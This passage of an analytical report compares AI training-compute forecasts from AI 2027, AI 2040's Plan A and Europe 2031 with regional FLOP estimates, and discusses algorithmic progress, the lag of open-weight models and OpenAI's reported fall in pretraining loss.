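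(1.9×10^6) × (9.89×10^14) × 0.35 × (2.9×10^7) ≈ 1.9×10^28 FLOP

This gives one model all of the company's training compute for nearly a year. That equals 100 days on 17 per cent of the world's chips, whereas Grok 4's run equalled 100 days on about 3 per cent of the chips in the United States.

Spending figures support the same conclusion. Dean assumed that OpenAI spent 40 per cent of its $5.4 billion compute bill for 2024 on training, or about $2.2 billion. That is more than four times Denain and Wu's estimate for that year's final training runs.

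Nothing published suggests that anyone is close to training a model with as much compute as Agent-2. At the 16-bit precision Dean's totals assume, Agent-2's 2×10^28 FLOP would take all of Colossus 2 about 440 days. Anthropic says most of the models it released in 2026 used less than 1/200 of that compute.

### From compute to superintelligence in AI 2027

In AI 2027, compute matters because it determines how much research a fictional company's AI systems can do. The scenario sets no FLOP threshold for AGI. By March 2027 the systems write software better than the best human engineers, and the company runs about 300,000 copies on 6 per cent of its hardware. Research on algorithms then goes 4 times as fast as it would with humans alone, 50 times as fast by the third quarter and 2,000 times as fast by the end of the year, when the AI is superintelligent.

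In AI 2027, the record for training compute only doubles between March and December 2027, slower than the recent growth of 5× per year. Growth slows because AI takes over its own development, and the automated researchers need chips to test their ideas. Romeo Dean's compute forecast for the scenario therefore raises the share of compute for experiments from 6 per cent in 2026 to 35 per cent in late 2027 and cuts the share for training.

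Dean also describes his forecast's sections on chip production and distribution as informed. He calls the section on how a company would divide its compute a best guess, and that is the part that has been wrong so far.

Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to AI 2027 saying that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a Japanese consultancy, the group judged in August 2026 that events were moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as AI 2027 had described.

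### AI 2027's China and its missing Europe

Dean expected China's share of the world's compute to stay at around 12 per cent. This was reasonable given the evidence at the time, since Pilz and colleagues found that 15 per cent of the performance of known AI supercomputers was in China and about 75 per cent was in the United States. Dean counted about half of the chips owned outside the two countries as effectively Chinese, because so many were in Malaysia and Singapore.

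His bolder assumption was that China would merge its efforts into one national project. By the end of 2027 it would devote 90 per cent of its AI compute to developing AGI, or about 12 million H100-equivalents. If the project used a fifth of them for one run, as the American leader does, 100 days would give:

(2.4×10^6) × (9.89×10^14) × 0.35 × (8.64×10^6) ≈ 7×10^27 FLOP

That is more than 60 times the central estimate for China. By late 2026 no such merger had happened, and dozens of Chinese developers still shared a stock of compute that was probably 5 to 10 per cent of the world's. The US government has also moved to restrict Chinese developers' use of chips rented abroad. Of AI 2027's compute assumptions, those about China look the least accurate so far.

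The forecast includes Europe in "rest of the world", whose owners hold 5 per cent of the stock in 2027, or 5 million H100-equivalents. Even if European owners held all of that, a training run using 1 per cent of it would reach only 1.5×10^26 FLOP, slightly more than Mistral could reach with its new chips near Paris.

### AI 2040: where do 60 billion chips come from?

Plan A in AI 2040 is the AI Futures Project's recommendation to governments, not its forecast. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive around 2030 without intervention. In 2029 the United States and China agree to declare their chips, inspect each other's data centres and pause all new training runs. Training resumes in 2030 under joint rules. AI progress stops in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resumes towards superintelligence only in 2040.

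In the version that Hamamoto read in early October 2026, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034. Under one of the scenario's inspection rules, companies must account for their chips if they hold more than 0.001 per cent of the world's compute, which Hamamoto gives as about 2,800 H100-equivalents. This implies a starting world stock of about 280 million around 2029, somewhat less than the 420 million there would be if chip sales doubled every year.

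Growing from 280 million to 60 billion H100-equivalents in five years takes 7.7 doublings, or one every eight months (2.9× per year). The world's stock grew about that fast in 2025, when it tripled, but it started from several million chips. The same inspection rule values 2,800 H100-equivalents at about $18 million, or $6,400 each. At that price, 60 billion would cost $380 trillion, more than three times the world's output in 2025. Even if chip performance per dollar improved 1.49× per year for five more years, they would cost about $52 trillion.

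Supplying the electricity would be just as hard. Epoch AI expected a new chip in 2030 to need about 430 watts per H100-equivalent. If efficiency then improves 40 per cent per year, 60 billion H100-equivalents of 2034 chips would draw 6.7 terawatts, some 220 times the capacity of all AI data centres at the end of 2025 and roughly twice the average output of all the world's power stations today.

An economy like today's could not supply any of this, so the scenario has AI and robots do the work. Past growth in compute has depended on resources from outside the AI industry, such as investors' savings, construction crews and engineers who take decades to train. If robots can build chip factories, power stations and more robots, the robots built each year add to the workforce for the next. Growth then depends on how quickly the whole system can copy itself, and trends measured while humans did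 the building are little help in estimating that speed.

According to Hamamoto, AI and robots do about 20 per cent of the world's work by value in 2032 and 85 per cent in 2035, and output grows by about 50 per cent in 2032. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the plan, put growth at about 85 per cent by 2032 to 2033. They add that governments hold growth to one doubling per year by selling tradable permits for compute.

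Many economists would reject these numbers. Hamamoto quotes James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, who considers 50 per cent growth in a year close to fantasy and says a rich country would do extraordinarily well to grow that much in five years. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the AI Futures Project accepts that mainstream economists expect growth to continue at about 3 per cent. It calls its economic model "relatively scrappy" and lists the robots' doubling time as an open question. The 60 billion figure assumes that the number of robots doubles every eight months. If it doubled every twelve months, it would reach only 9 billion in 2034.

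Chip manufacturing capacity alone may not rule out sixty billion H100-equivalents. That many running at peak speed for a year would perform about 2×10^33 FLOP. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt set a far higher limit, considering it unlikely that manufacturing capacity could provide more than 10^36 FLOP in total by 2034. Their limit comes from a shortage of skilled people, which automation would remove.

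### What would Plan A mean for each region's largest run?

Plan A gives the United States 35 per cent of the world's compute and robots, China 20 per cent and all other countries 45 per cent. Hamamoto's examples from the last group include Britain, France and Germany as well as India, Russia and South Korea, but none of them has its own figure.

The United States would have 21 billion of the 60 billion H100-equivalents. If one run used 3 per cent of them for 100 days, it would reach 2×10^30 FLOP, three times the central US estimate for 2034. China would have 12 billion. If one run used the same share of China's chips as in the past, 0.8 per cent, for the same time, it would reach 3×10^29 FLOP, about 25 times the central estimate for China. The increase is much larger for China because the treaty would give it far more chips than it could make or buy on its present course.

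Actual runs under the plan could be smaller, because it spreads frontier development across dozens of companies and regulators decide how capable a new model may be. But the regulators also hold back new algorithms and let progress come from larger training runs, on the grounds that a government can't recall a published idea the way it can switch off a data centre. A model of a given ability would therefore take more training compute than in an unregulated race.

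The AI Futures Project credits Tom Davidson with the objection that the plan's spare chips are "dry tinder". If the treaty collapsed, companies could use them for AI research and set off a faster intelligence explosion than the one the treaty prevented. Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author, concedes the problem on Reserve's podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*. To ensure that the chips would not survive a collapse, he would have China build its new data centres in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia. The rival could easily seize the data centres there, so the owner would rather destroy them first.

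In the forum discussion of the plan's announcement, one contributor prefers the reverse policy, in which governments restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. The contributor thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years. It would also keep the largest runs of the 2030s well below the central estimates. Two treaties with the same purpose could therefore have opposite effects on the size of the largest training runs.

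The link between compute and dates is more explicit here than in AI 2027. The AI Futures Project estimates that with a tenth of the research compute, the final acceleration to superintelligence would take six times as long, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. Most of the uncertainty is about how fast algorithms are improving now.

Hidden chips limit how well such a brake could work. By the end of 2029, each side is confident that the other is concealing no more than about 1 per cent of its compute. If China held 15 per cent of 280 million H100-equivalents, 1 per cent of its share would be 420,000 H100-equivalents. Those hidden chips could perform 1.3×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, about as much as the largest American run is likely to have used so far.

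### Why Plan A isn't a forecast of the default path

Hamamoto reports that five of the scenario's authors put the chance that governments carry out something like Plan A at 3 to 15 per cent. All five consider an unrestrained race most likely, at 25 to 50 per cent. In the race scenario, AI automates programming in early 2030 and superintelligence follows about a year later.

The figure of 60 billion chips therefore applies to a world with a treaty, permits and inspectors. The AI Futures Project expects much more extreme growth if nobody regulates it, so the figure should not be used as a high estimate for an unregulated world. The plan's slower timetable is also not a prediction that superintelligence will take until 2040.

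The AI Futures Project's expectations are closer to the trend for the years before any robot takeover of production. An earlier draft of Europe 2031's forecast describes the group's projection of 300 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide by 2030, down from the 435 gigawatts it had projected in 2025. The projection gave the United States 84 per cent and China 16 per cent by the end of the decade, leaving none for Europe.

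### Europe 2031: gigawatts and shares

Europe 2031 adopted most of that projection and extended it by a year using a flattening curve. It forecast 373 gigawatts in 2031, with annual growth slowing to 1.25× by then. To check the forecast, the report estimated the output of the world's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. About 700 machines could make enough AI chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031 if they made nothing else. If they spent half their time on AI chips, they could supply 390 to 430 gigawatts, slightly more than the forecast requires.

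AI's share of EUV capacity may be less than half. Enverus, an energy research company, estimates that AI used 20 to 25 per cent of the world's EUV capacity in 2025 and will use about 30 per cent in 2030. At 30 per cent, the same machines would provide 230 to 260 gigawatts. With the 30 gigawatts that already existed, the total in 2031 would be 260 to 290 gigawatts, about a quarter less than Europe 2031 projects.

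Enverus also expects AI chip production to reach 25 gigawatts a year by 2030, with a range of 18 to 35, while Europe 2031's path adds more than 50 gigawatts in an average year. Part of that gap may come from different measures. A data centre needs more than twice as much power as its chips draw, so if Enverus's figure covers only the chips, the two forecasts are nearly the same.

The regional shares come from different kinds of evidence:

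| Region | Share in 2031 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| United States | just under 70% | what remains after the others |
| China | about 15% | the AI Futures Project's expectations |
| Rest of the world | about 11% | announced projects in the Gulf, India, South Korea and elsewhere |
| Europe | slightly over 5% | a list of known and announced European data centres |

Capacity on the European list grows from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031. France has 37 per cent of the total, and Norway and Germany have 9 per cent each. The forecast assumes that developers will mostly complete the projects they have announced. Its draft had 17 gigawatts for 2031, so the total is sensitive to which projects are listed.

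Assuming the average chip in 2031 needs 430 watts per H100-equivalent, 373 gigawatts would power about 870 million H100-equivalents, roughly 600 million of them in the United States. If the largest US run used 3 per cent of the country's total, as in the past, it would reach 5×10^28 FLOP in 100 days, a third of the central estimate. China would have 15 per cent of the power, but its chips are less efficient by a factor of about 2.3, so it would have 56 million H100-equivalents and a largest run of 1.3×10^27 FLOP. Europe's 21 gigawatts would power about 49 million H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 1.5×10^27 FLOP using 1 per cent of them. The Chinese and European results are both within a factor of two of the central estimates.

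Europe 2031 treats compute as a source of bargaining power, arguing that a continent that hosts much of the world's compute is harder to cut off from the best models. It doesn't use compute to forecast when advanced AI will arrive, as the AI Futures Project does.

### What would a 15 per cent share do for Europe?

Europe 2031 therefore also describes an alternative in which Europe holds 15 per cent of the world's compute in 2031. This scenario assumes that chipmakers will already be producing all they can, so a larger share for Europe means smaller shares for other countries. The United States loses about 9 percentage points, China about 1.5, and other countries a little.

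Frederike Kaltheuner, a critic of the scenario, points out that the 15 per cent share applies to a total that the forecasters expect to grow more than tenfold. Europe would have to build 55 gigawatts of data centres in five years, and it has about 2 gigawatts now. Running continuously, those data centres would use about 480 terawatt-hours a year, more than Germany's total electricity consumption in 2024. The plan is therefore a bet on European demand for the largest American models. If cheaper models prove good enough for most purposes, or investors lose confidence, Europe will have spent public money on chips that lose value quickly.

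The present shortage of chips supports the forecasters, but it is weaker evidence about 2030 and 2031, when most of the European capacity would open. Larsen himself allows a small chance that today's kind of AI stops improving and the data centres turn out to be a poor investment. If the world total were lower, Europe would also need less capacity to meet the 15 per cent target, but governments would have to commit to land, power lines and subsidies years before they knew that total.

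Kaltheuner also notes that the proposal is to build with American cloud companies, mainly to run finished models rather than train new ones. Tripling the number of chips in Europe would then add little to the largest European run, because American developers' runs there would still count as American. At the usual 1 per cent share, 55 gigawatts would support a European run of about 4×10^27 FLOP, but only if a European developer could get 1.3 million H100-equivalents of that capacity for itself.

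### How much of the difference comes from each assumption?

AI 2027 exceeds the trend mostly because it gives one company's model a larger share of the chips for longer. Dean put about 50 of the world's 60 gigawatts in the United States, so roughly 83 million of his 100 million H100-equivalents would be American. At the past share of 3 per cent, they would support a run of 7.5×10^27 FLOP, less than twice the central estimate for 2027. The larger share and longer use account for the remaining factor of five.

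Such concentration is possible. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their share of compute about as quickly as Dean expected, but so far they have used the extra compute mostly to run experiments and serve customers rather than for one large training run.

In AI 2027, AI adds very little to its own supply of hardware, raising the efficiency of the average chip in 2027 from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's. In AI 2040, it accounts for most of the growth in that supply, which rises from 280 million H100-equivalents in 2029 to 60 billion in 2034. If the supply instead grew 1.75× per year, the rate implied by Europe 2031's slowdown after including gains in chip efficiency, it would reach 4.6 billion in 2034, a thirteenth of AI 2040's figure.

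The regional projections to 2040 leave out this effect. If robots took over production at the end of 2032 and the largest American run then grew 2.9× per year instead of 1.6×, it would be six times the central estimate by 2035. By 2040 it would reach about 1.2×10^33 FLOP, three times the top of the American range.

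## What does a gap in FLOP say about a gap in capability?

The largest American run probably used about 30 times as much compute as the largest Chinese one, yet the best downloadable Chinese model is only about three months behind the best American models by public release date. Developers differ widely in how much capability they get out of each FLOP.

A bigger run doesn't always produce a better model. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with about 2.1×10^26 FLOP, ten times GPT-4's total. Josh You told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. Anthropic rates models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to IT之家, GPT-4.5 scores 137 and OpenAI's o3 scores 149, although o3's base model predicts text less well than GPT-4.5's. GPT-4o's base model was about as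 good as o3's, but GPT-4o scores only 127. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between o3 and GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

### Getting more from each FLOP

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or training data that lets a developer reach the same result with fewer FLOP. A run's effective compute is its FLOP multiplied by the gain from this progress since a chosen year. If the number of FLOP needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year, a 10^26 FLOP run in 2026 has the same effective compute as a 3×10^26 FLOP run in 2025.

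The same rate shows how long a developer with a tenth of the leader's FLOP needs to match the leader's current model:

years to match = log(FLOP gap) ÷ log(yearly gain) = log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1

The follower gets there in about two years without adding a chip, though by then the leader will have moved on.

The 3× per year figure is Epoch AI's usual assumption, but measurements vary a lot. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of published model recipes and public datasets, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, that is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9× per year. At that rate, the follower with a tenth of the FLOP needs 3.6 years. But these runs used at most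 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of a large modern run, and the leading laboratories have private data and methods that may be better.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on the same hardware, gives a higher figure. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. That is a 33-fold gain in roughly two years, or between 5× and 6× per year. Some of the improvements made the chips work faster without reducing the FLOP, so the gain per FLOP was smaller.

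### How many months behind are the followers?

Most published lags concern open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on an Artificial Analysis index and found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, used data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Tom's Hardware reports Mozilla's result in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The cybersecurity figure below comes from Epoch AI, the Kimi K3 estimate from *On Kimi K3* by the newsletter writer thezvi, and the European range from Negele and colleagues.

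| Models | Date | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model | December 2026 | Benchmark index | 3 months |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | December 2026 | Benchmark index | 6 months |
| Open-weight models | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models | September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | One writer's judgement | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
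| European companies' models | December 2025 | Research review | 6 to 12 months |

The European range is a year old, but Mistral's Large 4 still trailed some Chinese open models in October 2026, so Europe remained further behind than China.

The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag grows by a day each day until the next release. It has varied much more over longer periods. Using a similar index, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* found a lag of 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and 2.2 months for DeepSeek's later V4-Pro.

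A lag measured in months can shrink even when the gap in ability stays the same. Epoch AI has estimated that open-weight models trail the leaders by an average of about 7 points on its index. The leading score has risen 14 points per year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points per year for models without reasoning. A 7-point gap therefore equals six months of progress at the newer rate and fourteen months at the older one.

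Benchmarks probably understate how far the followers trail. thezvi notes that Moonshot's published scores for K3 all came from running it at maximum effort, which typically took many more tokens than American models used in similar tests, and expects K3 to do less well in practice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring the whole history of the gap with one set of benchmarks, because every benchmark is a product of its time. Raschka adds that American laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. On the other hand, comparisons of open-weight models leave out China's closed models. In July 2026 Alibaba previewed a Qwen model that it ranked second only to Anthropic's Fable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*.

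The lags can be converted into FLOP. If the leaders' training compute grows 5× per year and their algorithms improve 3× per year, their effective compute grows 15× per year, so a model three months behind has about half the leader's effective compute (15^0.25 ≈ 2) and a model seven months behind has about a fifth. A 30-fold gap would mean a lag of fifteen months.

The best American models may not come from the largest American runs, which would explain much of this mismatch. Anthropic puts most of its 2026 models at less than 10^26 FLOP, under five times the rough estimate of 2×10^25 for Kimi K3. But Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 used 3×10^26 FLOP. If he is right, K3 used a fifteenth as much compute, which would normally put it a year behind, but its lag was 95 days when Moonshot released its weights.

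### How followers save compute

Copying published methods is the cheapest way to catch up. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors to the NanoGPT contest and estimated that each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. Most of that time went into ideas that failed, and anyone who copies the finished method gets the speed-up without repeating those failures. Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters that came from the contest, was later used to train Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, according to 4o4 AI.

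A follower can also distill a stronger model by training on its answers, and the follower's FLOP count doesn't include the compute used to train the stronger model. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot did. thezvi thinks Moonshot clearly used Claude's answers for K3 too, but that they explain only part of the result. Distillation works best for a follower well behind the leader, and a laboratory that caught up would have no stronger model to distill.

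The third saving is in experiments. A leader has to test many ideas to learn which work at scale, while a follower can often see which ones succeeded. If final runs take a tenth of a leader's research compute, a follower that could skip every experiment could repeat them with a tenth of that compute. Followers should therefore spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs than leaders do. Denain and Wu tested this with figures that MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed when they went public in January 2026. The last row below is calculated from the other two.

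| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share that went to final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Spending on final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

All three companies spent less than half of the money on final runs. MiniMax fits the theory, since OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute but only 15 times as much on final runs. But Z.ai was also a follower, and the share it spent on final runs was close to OpenAI's.

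MiniMax's higher share may come from a single model. Denain and Wu estimate that Hailuo 02, a video-generation model, accounted for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's final training compute and cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent, and its interval, 6.4 to 23.5 per cent, includes the central figures for both other companies. That adjustment goes too far, because it removes Hailuo's final runs but keeps the experiments behind them. All three companies' shares are also shares of spending, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP. With only three companies and errors this wide, the figures can't show how much followers save.

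### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how well a base model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts text kept out of its training data. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.91 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of 40 per cent, and a loss of 0.76 means 47 per cent.

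In November 2026 OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported its models' losses on a sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI reports that a later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to solve important open problems in mathematics. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further major new abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the newer rate and nearly three years at the older one.

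More FLOP alone can't explain the change. GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's training compute and had a loss of 0.876, only 0.034 lower. If every further tenfold increase lowered the loss by the same amount, reaching 0.76 would take:

(0.876 − 0.76) ÷ 0.034 ≈ 3.4 orders of magnitude

That is about 5×10^29 FLOP, or 2,600 times GPT-4.5's compute and 120 times what all of Colossus 2 could perform in 100 days at 16-bit precision. The calculation uses only two models, and OpenAI may have changed how it splits text into tokens between them, which would affect the comparison. But even if each tenfold increase in compute produced twice the gain, the run would need 1.1×10^28 FLOP, more than twice what Colossus 2 could perform in that time. Better methods or data must therefore account for most of the improvement.

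OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a smaller extent to AI doing some of its research. The forum user gw (2026) similarly writes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once, along with the chips it had gained in the meantime. If so, much of the steep fall in loss is a delayed, one-time gain. Loss has fallen by an average of about 0.06 per year in the roughly four years since GPT-3.5, which is a safer rate to project than 0.156.

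The measurement may also exaggerate the change. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but doubts that it is. The test sample is small and consists of code, so it may not show how fast the models improved at other things.

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and found that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR ruled out extra compute as the cause. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI for research, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, so outsiders can't check it.

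### What forecasts in FLOP leave out

In the central estimates, the largest American run grows about 63-fold between 2026 and 2030, and 6,300-fold by 2040. The next table multiplies those figures by two possible rates of algorithmic progress.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute, 2026 to 2030 | 2026 to 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63× | 6,300× |
| 1.9× | 800× | 5×10^7 |
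| 3× | 5,000× | 3×10^10 |

By 2040, the two rates of algorithmic progress lead to a 600-fold difference in effective compute, much more than the 40-fold uncertainty in the American FLOP count. Nobody knows whether either rate can last another fourteen years. A FLOP forecast is therefore little help in predicting when AI will reach a given ability without a separate forecast of algorithmic progress.

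Growth in training compute has shown no sign of speeding up since 2020, yet Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, which it attributes to reasoning models. Anyone projecting capability from FLOP alone in 2023 would have missed that change.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that laboratories use loss to agree on limits that none of them will cross until they can monitor their models better. Unlike a FLOP threshold, such a limit would account for better pre-training methods. But Kaplan (2026) objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

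### Why raw FLOP still matters

Algorithms spread between developers, and a leader can use a follower's published methods on more chips. If every developer had the same methods and data, a 30-fold gap in FLOP would be a 30-fold gap in effective compute. Kimi K3 is an example of what scale can do. Moonshot used three to seven times as much compute for it as for K2, and thezvi credits K3's size for many of its gains. He expects it to be a while before Moonshot can make another such jump.

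However, a company can own many chips and still lag. Amazon had the world's largest AI data centre for much of the year to May 2026, though it rents out a lot of its capacity, and its Ergo model was still 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's sample with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, which is close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model but much worse than 0.76.

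Laboratories also use compute to research better algorithms. If AI systems now do a growing share of that research, as METR believes they do at Anthropic, a laboratory with more chips can run more of these systems and test more of their ideas. Laboratories that are behind would get the resulting methods only after someone published, leaked or rediscovered them, so the lags measured in 2026 could grow.

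A finished model needs chips to run on. Mozilla's setup for serving Kimi K3 lists 64 or more AI chips, so few people who download the model can use it at full size. The United States is likely to have about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2030 and China about 5 per cent. If both countries had equally good models that needed the same compute per copy, and used the same share of their compute to run them, the United States could run about 14 times as many copies.
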